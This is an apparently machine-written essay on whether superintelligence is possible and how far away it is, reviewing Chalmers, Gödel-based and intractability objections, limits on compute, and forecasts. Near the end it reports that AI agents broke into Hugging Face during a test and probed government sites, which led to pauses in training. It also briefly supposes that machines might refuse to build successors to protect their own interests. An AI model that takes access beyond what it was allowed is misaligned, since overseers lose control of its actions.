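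Society would have much less time to respond to each new invention. Countries began signing the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, twenty-three years after the first atomic bomb in 1945. If technology moved ten times as fast, diplomats would have a little over two years to respond to a comparable invention. They would still need to negotiate, hold votes and build trust, and AI might not be able to make these ten times faster.

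*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave such problems to a future superintelligence, partly because of the order in which abilities arrive. An AI that can help someone design a dangerous virus may appear years before one that can organise the world's defences. Other decisions lose their value if people wait. Once one government or company controls the most powerful AI, it may be too late to ask an AI how to share that control fairly.

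According to Jones, weak links delay the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". AI has to improve almost every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, while someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one. A system that is superhuman only at software would add little to GDP by his calculation, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system. Jones thinks the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year on AI safety, about a third of 1 percent of its GDP.

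This is a strong practical case for the period view because it requires no single decisive moment. Inventions could arrive separately, each with some warning, and governments could still fall further behind with every one. But the case depends on new technologies mattering soon after their invention.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that requirement in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will probably take decades. They also regard electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

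Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing applications, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those applications and change how they work. Methods can improve very fast while diffusion stays slow. When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

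Radiology fits their account. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Ten years later, there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains this by the many things they do besides reading scans.

One reply is that AI could do much of the adapting itself. Factories had to reorganise around the electric motor, but a digital worker of the kind Coey describes could use the same email, documents and software as a human employee. A second is that new companies could build their business around AI from the start and take customers from those that were slow to change. Safety tests, legal approval and construction would still take time. Both replies are more convincing for office work than for hospitals, power stations and other places where mistakes can kill people.

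Another reply is that some of the most important uses of AI need hardly any diffusion. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. An army or a criminal group can also use AI without waiting for ordinary businesses to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy as a whole while a few organisations change very quickly.

### Adoption so far

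The evidence from ordinary companies fits the slow account. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If both forecasts are right, the firms will need slightly less labour.

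The expected productivity gain is a little under half a percent a year, which is between economists' forecasts for the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with an estimate of 0.7 points.

Output and revenue figures can also leave out some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users get far more value from chatbots than AI companies earn from them.

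The survey is evidence against the expectation that the AI of 2023 to 2026 would transform ordinary businesses by itself. It is weaker evidence against the forecast of a century of progress in a decade, because that forecast applies only once AI can replace human researchers. Weak-link models also predict small effects at this stage, whether or not growth later explodes.

AI has gone furthest in software development, but even there it has increased finished work less than the amount of code. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But the company's engineers estimated that their productivity had risen only about fourfold, and technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

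These figures come from different groups, and lines of code are a poor measure of work, but weak links could produce a gap of this size. If writing code takes a third of an engineer's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job gets done only 1.4 times as fast. If writing code takes half the time, the job gets done 1.8 times as fast. For a much larger speedup, AI would have to take over other parts of the job, such as deciding what to build, checking that it works and persuading people to use it.

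## Arguments that superintelligence is impossible

Slow adoption and physical bottlenecks could delay superintelligence or weaken its effects, but some critics think that nobody can build it at all. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case they have to answer. It has three premises:

- People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- If they do, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
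- If that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

If all three premises are true, there will be superintelligence. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, provided that no disaster or deliberate decision stopped the work.

He gave two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey physical laws, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce how people behave. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

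Whether AI would pass the human level depends on how developers reached that level. Having children produces human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to go further. Copying a brain has the same drawback, since a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. If developers instead trained a system, they could improve the training method and run it for longer, so Chalmers expected AI to pass the human level soon afterwards.

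### Whether better minds build better minds

The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true and people build an AI 10 percent more intelligent than they are, that AI can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The table sets human intelligence at 1 and compares this growth with a case where each gain is only half the previous one.

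| Generations of AI | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

Every generation improves on the last in both columns, but only the steady gains lead to superintelligence. The shrinking gains are an example of what Yudkowsky called a fizzle.

Chalmers thought this was perhaps the most promising place to attack his argument, and Thorstad attacks it there by claiming that good ideas get harder to find. But Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries a journal published on his article focused on this point.

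His main defence is that the thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, through enough generations to reach superintelligence. If each generation were 10 percent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations. He also compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance, and argued that a fairly small difference in ability had made an enormous difference to the result. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on other people's work and we can learn little from one spectacular success about how much extra intelligence usually helps.

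### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1994, disputed the premise that people will build human-level AI. Both used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to argue that no computer can match human mathematical insight.

Let F be any set of mechanical proof rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that means "F cannot prove G". If F could prove G, it could also prove that it had proved G, which would contradict G. So if F is consistent, meaning it never contradicts itself, it can't prove G. That is what G states, so G is true.

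Lucas argued that a person can follow this reasoning for any machine and see that its G is true, while the machine can't prove G. He concluded that the human mind must be different from every machine.

The usual reply is that a person can see that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms, but rules that matched a whole human mind would be too complicated for anyone to tell by looking whether they were consistent. Since people sometimes contradict themselves, such rules might well be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply.

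People also have blind spots of the same kind. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," but everyone else can see that it is true. This doesn't make him less intelligent than they are.

Chalmers adds that superintelligence doesn't have to run on an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are physical, so engineers might build devices that use them too. The objection would be much stronger if something nonphysical helped control human behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it affects the brain in a way nobody could reproduce.

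Some writers now apply Gödel's theorem to language models. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that every step of training produces a new finite system with its own unprovable statement, so training can never remove the limit. Even if that is right, a system doesn't have to prove every truth to be superintelligent, only to do much better than people. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) also derives limits on AI from Gödel's and Turing's results, but explicitly doesn't try to show that human reasoning escapes those limits.

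The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. A machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing.

### Whether human-like AI would take too long to build

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues accept that the mind may be a form of computation. They argue that building a human-like mind is possible in principle but would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

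They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, A, that fits in her computer's memory and meets this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

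B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and a program must beat it by a margin ε(n), where n measures how complex the situations are. The margin can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 5 out of 100 behaviours are human-like and the margin is 1/n with n = 100, a program only has to succeed 6 percent of the time. Dr Ingenia's method also needs only a small chance of finding such a program.

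The proof links her task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The problem is to decide, from example inputs labeled 0 or 1, whether a short program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, she could also use it to solve Hirahara's problem. She would run it on the examples several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there probably isn't one. Since no fast method can solve Hirahara's problem, no fast method can do what Dr Ingenia wants.

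A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Like most intractability results, this one assumes the widely believed but unproven conjecture that the hardest problems of this type have no fast solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades can only be a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously.

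In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. The proof requires a method that can learn from almost any set of examples, including ones generated by a code designed to be unbreakable. Dr Ingenia only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, which is highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always follow the rules.

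Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" wouldn't change the mathematics. The same proof would then show that computers can't learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though they have done this well since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones. A type of problem can be intractable in general even though many instances of it are easy.

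The proof might still work if some human behaviour were as hard to learn as a secret code. For example, people can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, and nobody could predict the results without knowing the steps. Guerzhoy replies that this would matter only if the unlearnable behaviour were interesting in its own right. He claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI infeasible, not that he has proved it feasible.

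Language models are further evidence that human behaviour is easier to learn than the theorem requires. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 500 of them could sensibly come next in a passage. A random choice would be sensible 1 percent of the time, while current models choose a sensible word almost every time. Van Rooij and colleagues think such successes can't carry over to much more complex situations. No success at a fixed size could refute a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit. But the situations people face are also limited in size, so the theorem alone can't show that they are too complex for AI to learn.

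Superintelligence also doesn't have to be human-like. Chess programs play better than any person without playing like one, and a theorem about imitating people would not rule out machines that exceed them in other ways.

### Whether the brain is too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the brain is a complex system, whose parts affect one another in ways that keep changing and depend on their surroundings. Mathematicians can't write equations that predict such systems accurately. Because computers can only run mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

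Predicting a system is different from building something that behaves like it. Forecasters can't predict the weather on a particular day two months ahead, but their models still produce realistic storms and seasons. An AI likewise doesn't have to predict what a particular person will do next. Chalmers's argument from copying the brain requires only that the copy behave approximately like a human.

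Developers also don't need a theory of intelligence to produce it. Evolution produced intelligence without one, and engineers who train a neural network usually can't explain how it does what it does. Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this reply in a 2019 paper, arguing that machine learning could not be extended to cope with human dialogue in its full generality. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make mistakes that few people would, so whether they have reached "full generality" is open to dispute, but they have gone much further than the argument suggested they could.

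### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kevin Kelly, who doubted that superhuman AI would bring immortality, also questioned the idea of superhuman AI in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and that no single scale runs from mice to humans to machines. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which few people could do. If Kelly is right, "more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning.

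The AI researcher François Chollet added in an essay the same year that intelligence depends on its setting. He gave the example of a human brain in an octopus's body, which might not survive long on the sea floor. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation, including books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would achieve much less than advocates of an intelligence explosion expect.

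These objections apply mainly to the step beyond human intelligence, but many abilities can be compared without a single scale. Suppose Ann scores 90 on a mathematics test and 20 on a persuasion test, while Ben scores 50 and 80. Which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight each test gets. But a machine that scores 95 and 90 beats both of them whatever the weights are. Superintelligence is usually defined as greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains, so that comparison doesn't need a single scale either.

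Chalmers also restated his argument without using the word "intelligence". This version requires an ability, such as programming, that machines can use to produce successors with more of that ability. It also requires other abilities to rise along with it. If machines that are better at programming can build systems that are better at science, science could improve rapidly even if nobody ever defined intelligence.

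Kelly's view, like Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capability, suggests that an explosion in programming ability might not spread to other abilities. Chalmers accepts that it is an open question how far such abilities rise together. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, but that doesn't show that the same would be true of machines.

Chollet's point about civilisation is weaker against a machine that can use the same books and tools as people, but stronger if the machine has to build its own factories or wait for experiments, as Kelly and Thorstad also argue.

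### Faster thinking and better thinking

Faster thinking also does not necessarily produce greater intelligence. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections appear in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), observed that a dog would never beat a decent human player at chess, no matter how fast it could think.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, examined the effects of speeding up a mind, its surroundings, or both. If both run twice as fast, nobody inside notices any difference. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from the same information. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about it.

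Hutter concluded that a huge increase in computing speed might not feel like an intelligence explosion to anyone. Simulated people in a simulated world would carry on as usual while the outside world seemed to slow down. People outside would see the simulation become too fast to follow.

Even a human-level mind running a thousand times as fast as ours could do a century of thinking in about five weeks, although its experiments would run no faster. Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence, but he expects a large increase in speed with a small increase in intelligence to have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

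### A ceiling is not an impossibility

Intelligence may have an upper limit, and Hutter shows that it does by at least one measure. This measure, which he developed with Shane Legg, scores every agent between 0 and 1 on how well it achieves its goals across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The best possible agent, AIXI, has the highest score. No computer can run AIXI, so real machines could get closer to the limit but never reach it.

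Games show what such a limit might mean. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never loses, and children soon reach that level. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but no existing computer can do that. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

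A limit on the score also doesn't limit the benefit of a higher score. When many agents are close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of them wins, as a split second often does in a race.

Ord lists several ceilings that AI might reach. The last column of the table suggests what could raise each of them.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
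| Reasoning itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict some chaotic systems. | Nothing |
| Resources | The solar system has only one star, and spreading to others would be slow. | Expansion into space |
| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. | A different kind of computer |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power. | A different kind of AI |
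| Training data | Data are scarce for many skills, especially ones that people can't put into words. | Practice and new experiments |
| The starting system | Weaknesses in the first self-improving AI may stop its progress early. | A fresh start with another design |

Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels. Hutter guessed that no explosion would happen with fixed computing power, even if algorithms improved. If he is right, the software loop would stall without more chips.

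Most of these ceilings could be far above the human level. Superintelligence is impossible only if one of them cannot be raised and is too low for any machine to greatly exceed human intelligence.

### Whether the ceiling could be near the human level

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit on intelligence. Hutter agrees but can't rule out that people are already nearly as good at achieving their goals as anything could be. In that case, a machine with vastly more computing power would be more intelligent than we are, but not incomprehensibly so.

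The physical limits on the human brain give some reason to doubt that superintelligence is impossible. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. A larger one would need more food and make birth more dangerous. Machines don't have these constraints. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

Chips use much more energy than brains for the same amount of computing, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage. Hutter cites estimates that the brain does 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second on 700 watts. If all 100 megawatts went to these chips, their raw computing power would equal that of 14,000 to 140,000 brains. The number would be much lower if single neurons do far more computing than these estimates assume, as a minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop suspected.

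More computing power doesn't necessarily bring more intelligence. Elephants, for example, have brains about three times as heavy as ours but aren't more intelligent. The human brain is small and uses little power, which suggests that a system with far more computing resources is possible, but we can't infer from this how much more intelligent it would be.

Games provide more direct evidence against a ceiling near the human level, because the best chess and Go programs are much stronger than any human player. Human training data didn't limit programs such as AlphaZero either, because they learned by playing against themselves instead of copying people. But where answers are hard to check, as with political advice, a system that learned mostly from human examples might stay closer to the human level.

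### What AI has done by 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

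AI has also contributed to new mathematics. In *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026), researchers reduced an open question about stochastic gradient descent, a method used to train neural networks, to an inequality and gave it to an AI. The AI proved the inequality for an exponent of 0.75, and no proof could have gone beyond 0.753, so the weak step was the humans' reduction. But when the researchers asked AI models to answer the whole question, one of them sometimes misread it as a much easier one, a mistake the researchers thought few human experts would make.

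These results don't refute Lucas and Penrose, who claimed that some human insight is beyond any computer. A computer could lack that insight and still prove difficult theorems. But the results make the claim less important in practice, because much research-level mathematics doesn't need such insight, if it exists.

Another supposed barrier is that deep learning models struggle to adapt to anything new. Chollet made this argument in *Future of AI*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, where he described the models as large curves fitted to data. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he helped start, measures this ability with unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The best AI scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026 and 30 percent in July. In September, the foundation reported a score of 62.7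 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent using software, partly designed by OpenAI, that managed the model's working memory. Some of the improvement can therefore come from the tools around a model, which fits Chollet's view that intelligence depends on its setting. Whatever the source of the improvement, difficulty with new games was not a permanent barrier.

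Success on many tests doesn't establish general intelligence. Suppose researchers picked 30 domains at random and AI beat people in all of them. An AI that was worse than people in a tenth of all domains would still do this about 4 percent of the time, so a perfect record wouldn't completely rule out substantial gaps. Real tests are also far from random. Researchers tend to choose tasks with answers they can check, and AI companies train their systems on similar tasks.

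Benchmarks are therefore better at refuting claims that machines can never do something than at proving that they can do everything.

### What the objections would establish

The table shows what would follow if each objection were sound.

| Objection | Premise it attacks | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| No computer can match human mathematical insight. | Human-level AI | Ordinary computers would always lack one human ability. They could still exceed people in most other ways, and another kind of device might have that ability. |
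| Learning human-like behaviour is intractable. | Human-level AI | Nobody could build a faithful imitation of a human mind in a realistic time. AI that was unlike people could still exceed them. |
| The brain is too complex to model. | Human-level AI | No computer could have the full range of human intelligence. Computers could still outdo people at many separate tasks. |
| Intelligence is not one quantity. | AI beyond the human level | Progress in one ability might not spread to others. A machine could still exceed people in each of them. |
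| Each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one. | AI far beyond the human level | Self-improvement would fade out. People could still raise AI's abilities with more computing power or new methods. |
| Intelligence has a ceiling. | AI far beyond the human level | Progress would eventually stop. Superintelligence would be impossible only if the ceiling were close to the human level. |

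## Conditions under which superintelligence would be remote

Superintelligence could be possible and still be a very long way off. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded an institute for brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011). They supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" but expected it to be "a very long time coming".

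Superintelligence could be decades away for several reasons. Progress in understanding might get harder as the field advances. The supply of chips, electricity, money and data might stop growing. Today's methods might lack something essential. People might also stop the work, by choice or because of a war or another disaster.

### If understanding gets harder as it advances

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Scientists would have to work enormously faster than they do now to understand the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date.

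Allen and Greaves expected the brain to get harder to understand as scientists learn more, and called this the complexity brake. Their reason, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was that every closer look at the brain reveals more variation among neurons.

Even a mild slowdown in research could delay superintelligence for a very long time. Suppose that brain science needs ten more advances and that the first takes five years. If the others also take five years each, the work takes 50 years. If each advance takes 30 percent less time than the one before, the total falls to 16 years. If each takes 30 percent more, the total rises to 213 years.

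In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered Allen mainly by arguing that the brain repeats the same patterns a great many times. He estimated that the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, far too little to specify every connection separately. To simulate a pancreas, a researcher would study one islet cell closely and then model a large group of them, and he thought the same approach would work for the brain. This is a good reason to think that the brain's initial design is fairly simple. But a simple design can produce something very hard to understand, and much of an adult brain's structure comes from experience.

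Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed a similar idea, the slowdown hypothesis, in 2012. They thought the philosophical objections to human-like AI all failed, but that the recent history of neuroscience and AI pointed to slowing progress. Yudkowsky replied with his argument from human evolution. He added that nobody had built a realistic model that fits the history of brains and technology, lets machines design machines, and still avoids an explosion. Economists have since partly met that challenge with models that include the loop and produce no explosion when r is below 1.

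The strongest evidence against the complexity brake is that AI developers mostly avoided it. They trained large neural networks on text and images with little new knowledge of the brain, so slow progress in neuroscience did not stop them. This approach is closest to Allen's third route. AI research has its own version of the brake, since new ideas also seem to get harder to find, but so far companies have made up for this with more researchers and computers.

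### If the inputs stop growing

That remedy works only while the supply of computers and data keeps growing. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the AI100 study, a five-yearly review of AI by a committee of experts, found in 2026 that developers were running into limits on both. One response has been to have models use more computing power to reason through each answer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five.

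The length of the delay depends on how much additional effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by software efficiency) superintelligence needs. Nobody knows the figure, so the table covers three possibilities. It assumes that computing power has been growing fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, which is close to recent rates, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year.

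| Increase needed in effective compute | Spending and software keep growing | Spending is flat, software keeps improving | Spending is flat and software stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 4 years | 6 years | 27 years |
| 1 million-fold | 6 years | 10 years | 41 years |
| 1 billion-fold | 8 years | 14 years | 62 years |

A limit on spending would delay superintelligence by only a few years if software kept improving, but by decades if software progress also stalled. Spending limits could cause that stall, because researchers need computing power to test new software.

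Computing power can probably keep growing for a few more years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could keep quadrupling the computing power used in training runs each year until 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit. Funding would then become a serious problem. If the cost of a training run started at $1 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $2.2 trillion after seven years.

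Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Part of his case is about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could expand this with little extra computing power while it was a tiny part of training. If it starts at 1 percent of the computing power, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. A second tenfold increase raises the total by 83 percent, and a third makes it 5.5 times as large. After that, further gains require much more computing power.

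No such slowdown was obvious by October 2026. The AI100 committee called the pace of the previous five years unprecedented, though it also described the limits on data and computing power. Ord's forecast starts in 2027, so the lack of an obvious slowdown before then doesn't refute it.

### If today's methods lack something essential

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks that intelligence requires an internal model of the physical world and that a machine can't get one from text alone.

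LeCun has also argued that small errors compound. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each step, its chance of getting n steps in a row right is (1 − e)^n. When e is 1 percent, the model completes a hundred steps without error 37 percent of the time and almost never completes a thousand.

This argument assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. If it notices and fixes 99 of every 100 errors, it gets through a thousand steps 90 percent of the time. Long tasks test this directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the time horizon at which AI succeeds on 80 percent of software tasks at 1.5 hours in April 2026 and a little over three hours in May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. If errors built up as LeCun described, the horizon should have stayed short.

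One of LeCun's examples also looks weaker now. In a 2022 podcast interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His doubt is more convincing for robots, which need to predict the physical world accurately enough to act in it.

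The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks learn statistical patterns, fail in unfamiliar situations and also need explicit symbolic reasoning. In September 2026 he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra had reached human-level generality, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). The best evidence against him is Astra's performance on research mathematics and on games whose rules it had to discover. But Astra also used software that managed its memory, so Marcus can reasonably argue that language models needed help. If that kind of help is enough, language models lacked much less than he and LeCun suggested.

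Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In the poll, 52 percent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19 percent said that current methods are enough. But some of those who think a breakthrough is necessary don't think AGI is remote. Since 66 percent said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, the two groups add up to 118 percent, so at least 18 percent must have given both answers.

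Fifteen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the choice to be harder for AI. One said that most ideas are mediocre, a few matter enormously, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. Another thought the crucial threshold was the ability of a model to rank its own answers, which models could not do until recently.

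The delay from missing ideas is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many are missing. If researchers had an even chance of finding one within any ten years, they would wait about 14 years on average. If they needed three, one after another, they would wait about 43. AI that is already good at running experiments might shorten the search.

### If people stop, or a disaster stops them

Chalmers used "defeater" for anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters are cases where people don't want to build more intelligent AI, or where somebody prevents them. He considered these the most likely.

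Reluctance to build more intelligent machines could arise at any stage. People might refuse to build human-level AI, or might build it and go no further. More intelligent machines might decline to build their own successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judged that successors would threaten their interests. A single machine determined to build a more intelligent one could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but other machines might be able to stop it if it came later.

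Chalmers also described discussing the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the US government would not prevent such AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

Safety failures held up AI development in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training its latest models until it could add safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). In 2020, before these delays, Kurzweil had compared ethical debates to "stones in a stream" and said that they had not held up these technologies for even a week, as quoted in Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*.

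Calls for a wider slowdown grew at the same time. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for one and that OpenAI's chief executive told staff he was open to it. Geoffrey Hinton has signed a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

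Voluntary pauses by one company are likely to be short. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, asked about a hundred people how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research. About 40 percent of them came from leading AI companies. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answer was three months, and that people expected the company to give up only a third of that lead, or one month, for safety.

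To delay superintelligence by decades, governments would need to agree on limits and enforce them, and enforcement would get harder with time. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, a system that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a ban would need only two after ten years. The delay would last only if the ban also slowed software research, which it probably would.

War could also cause a long delay. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and replacements would take years to build. A nuclear war could set technology back much further. Disasters matter more if superintelligence is already distant for some other reason, because there is more time for one to happen. If a disaster large enough to stop AI development has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one is about 5 percent over five years and 39 percent over fifty.

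### What forecasters say, and what they were answering

Forecasters usually give a median date, the year by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Their medians for advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they answer different questions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | What forecasters assume | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible. | About 2028 |
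| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. | Science continues without major disruption. | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI on the market can outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. | This happens before 2100. | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | People could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. | Science continues without major disruption. | 2098 |

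AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and an August update moved it slightly earlier. The August update relied mainly on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and that AI could replace the human programmers when it reaches 20. In the simplest version of the calculation, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, putting the date at May 2028.

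If the uplift is only 1.2 and the doubling time is ten months, the same calculation gives early 2032. Even on these cautious figures, replacing programmers isn't remote, though the trend could break. But that milestone is far short of superintelligence, or even of the milestone the Forecasting Research Institute chose.

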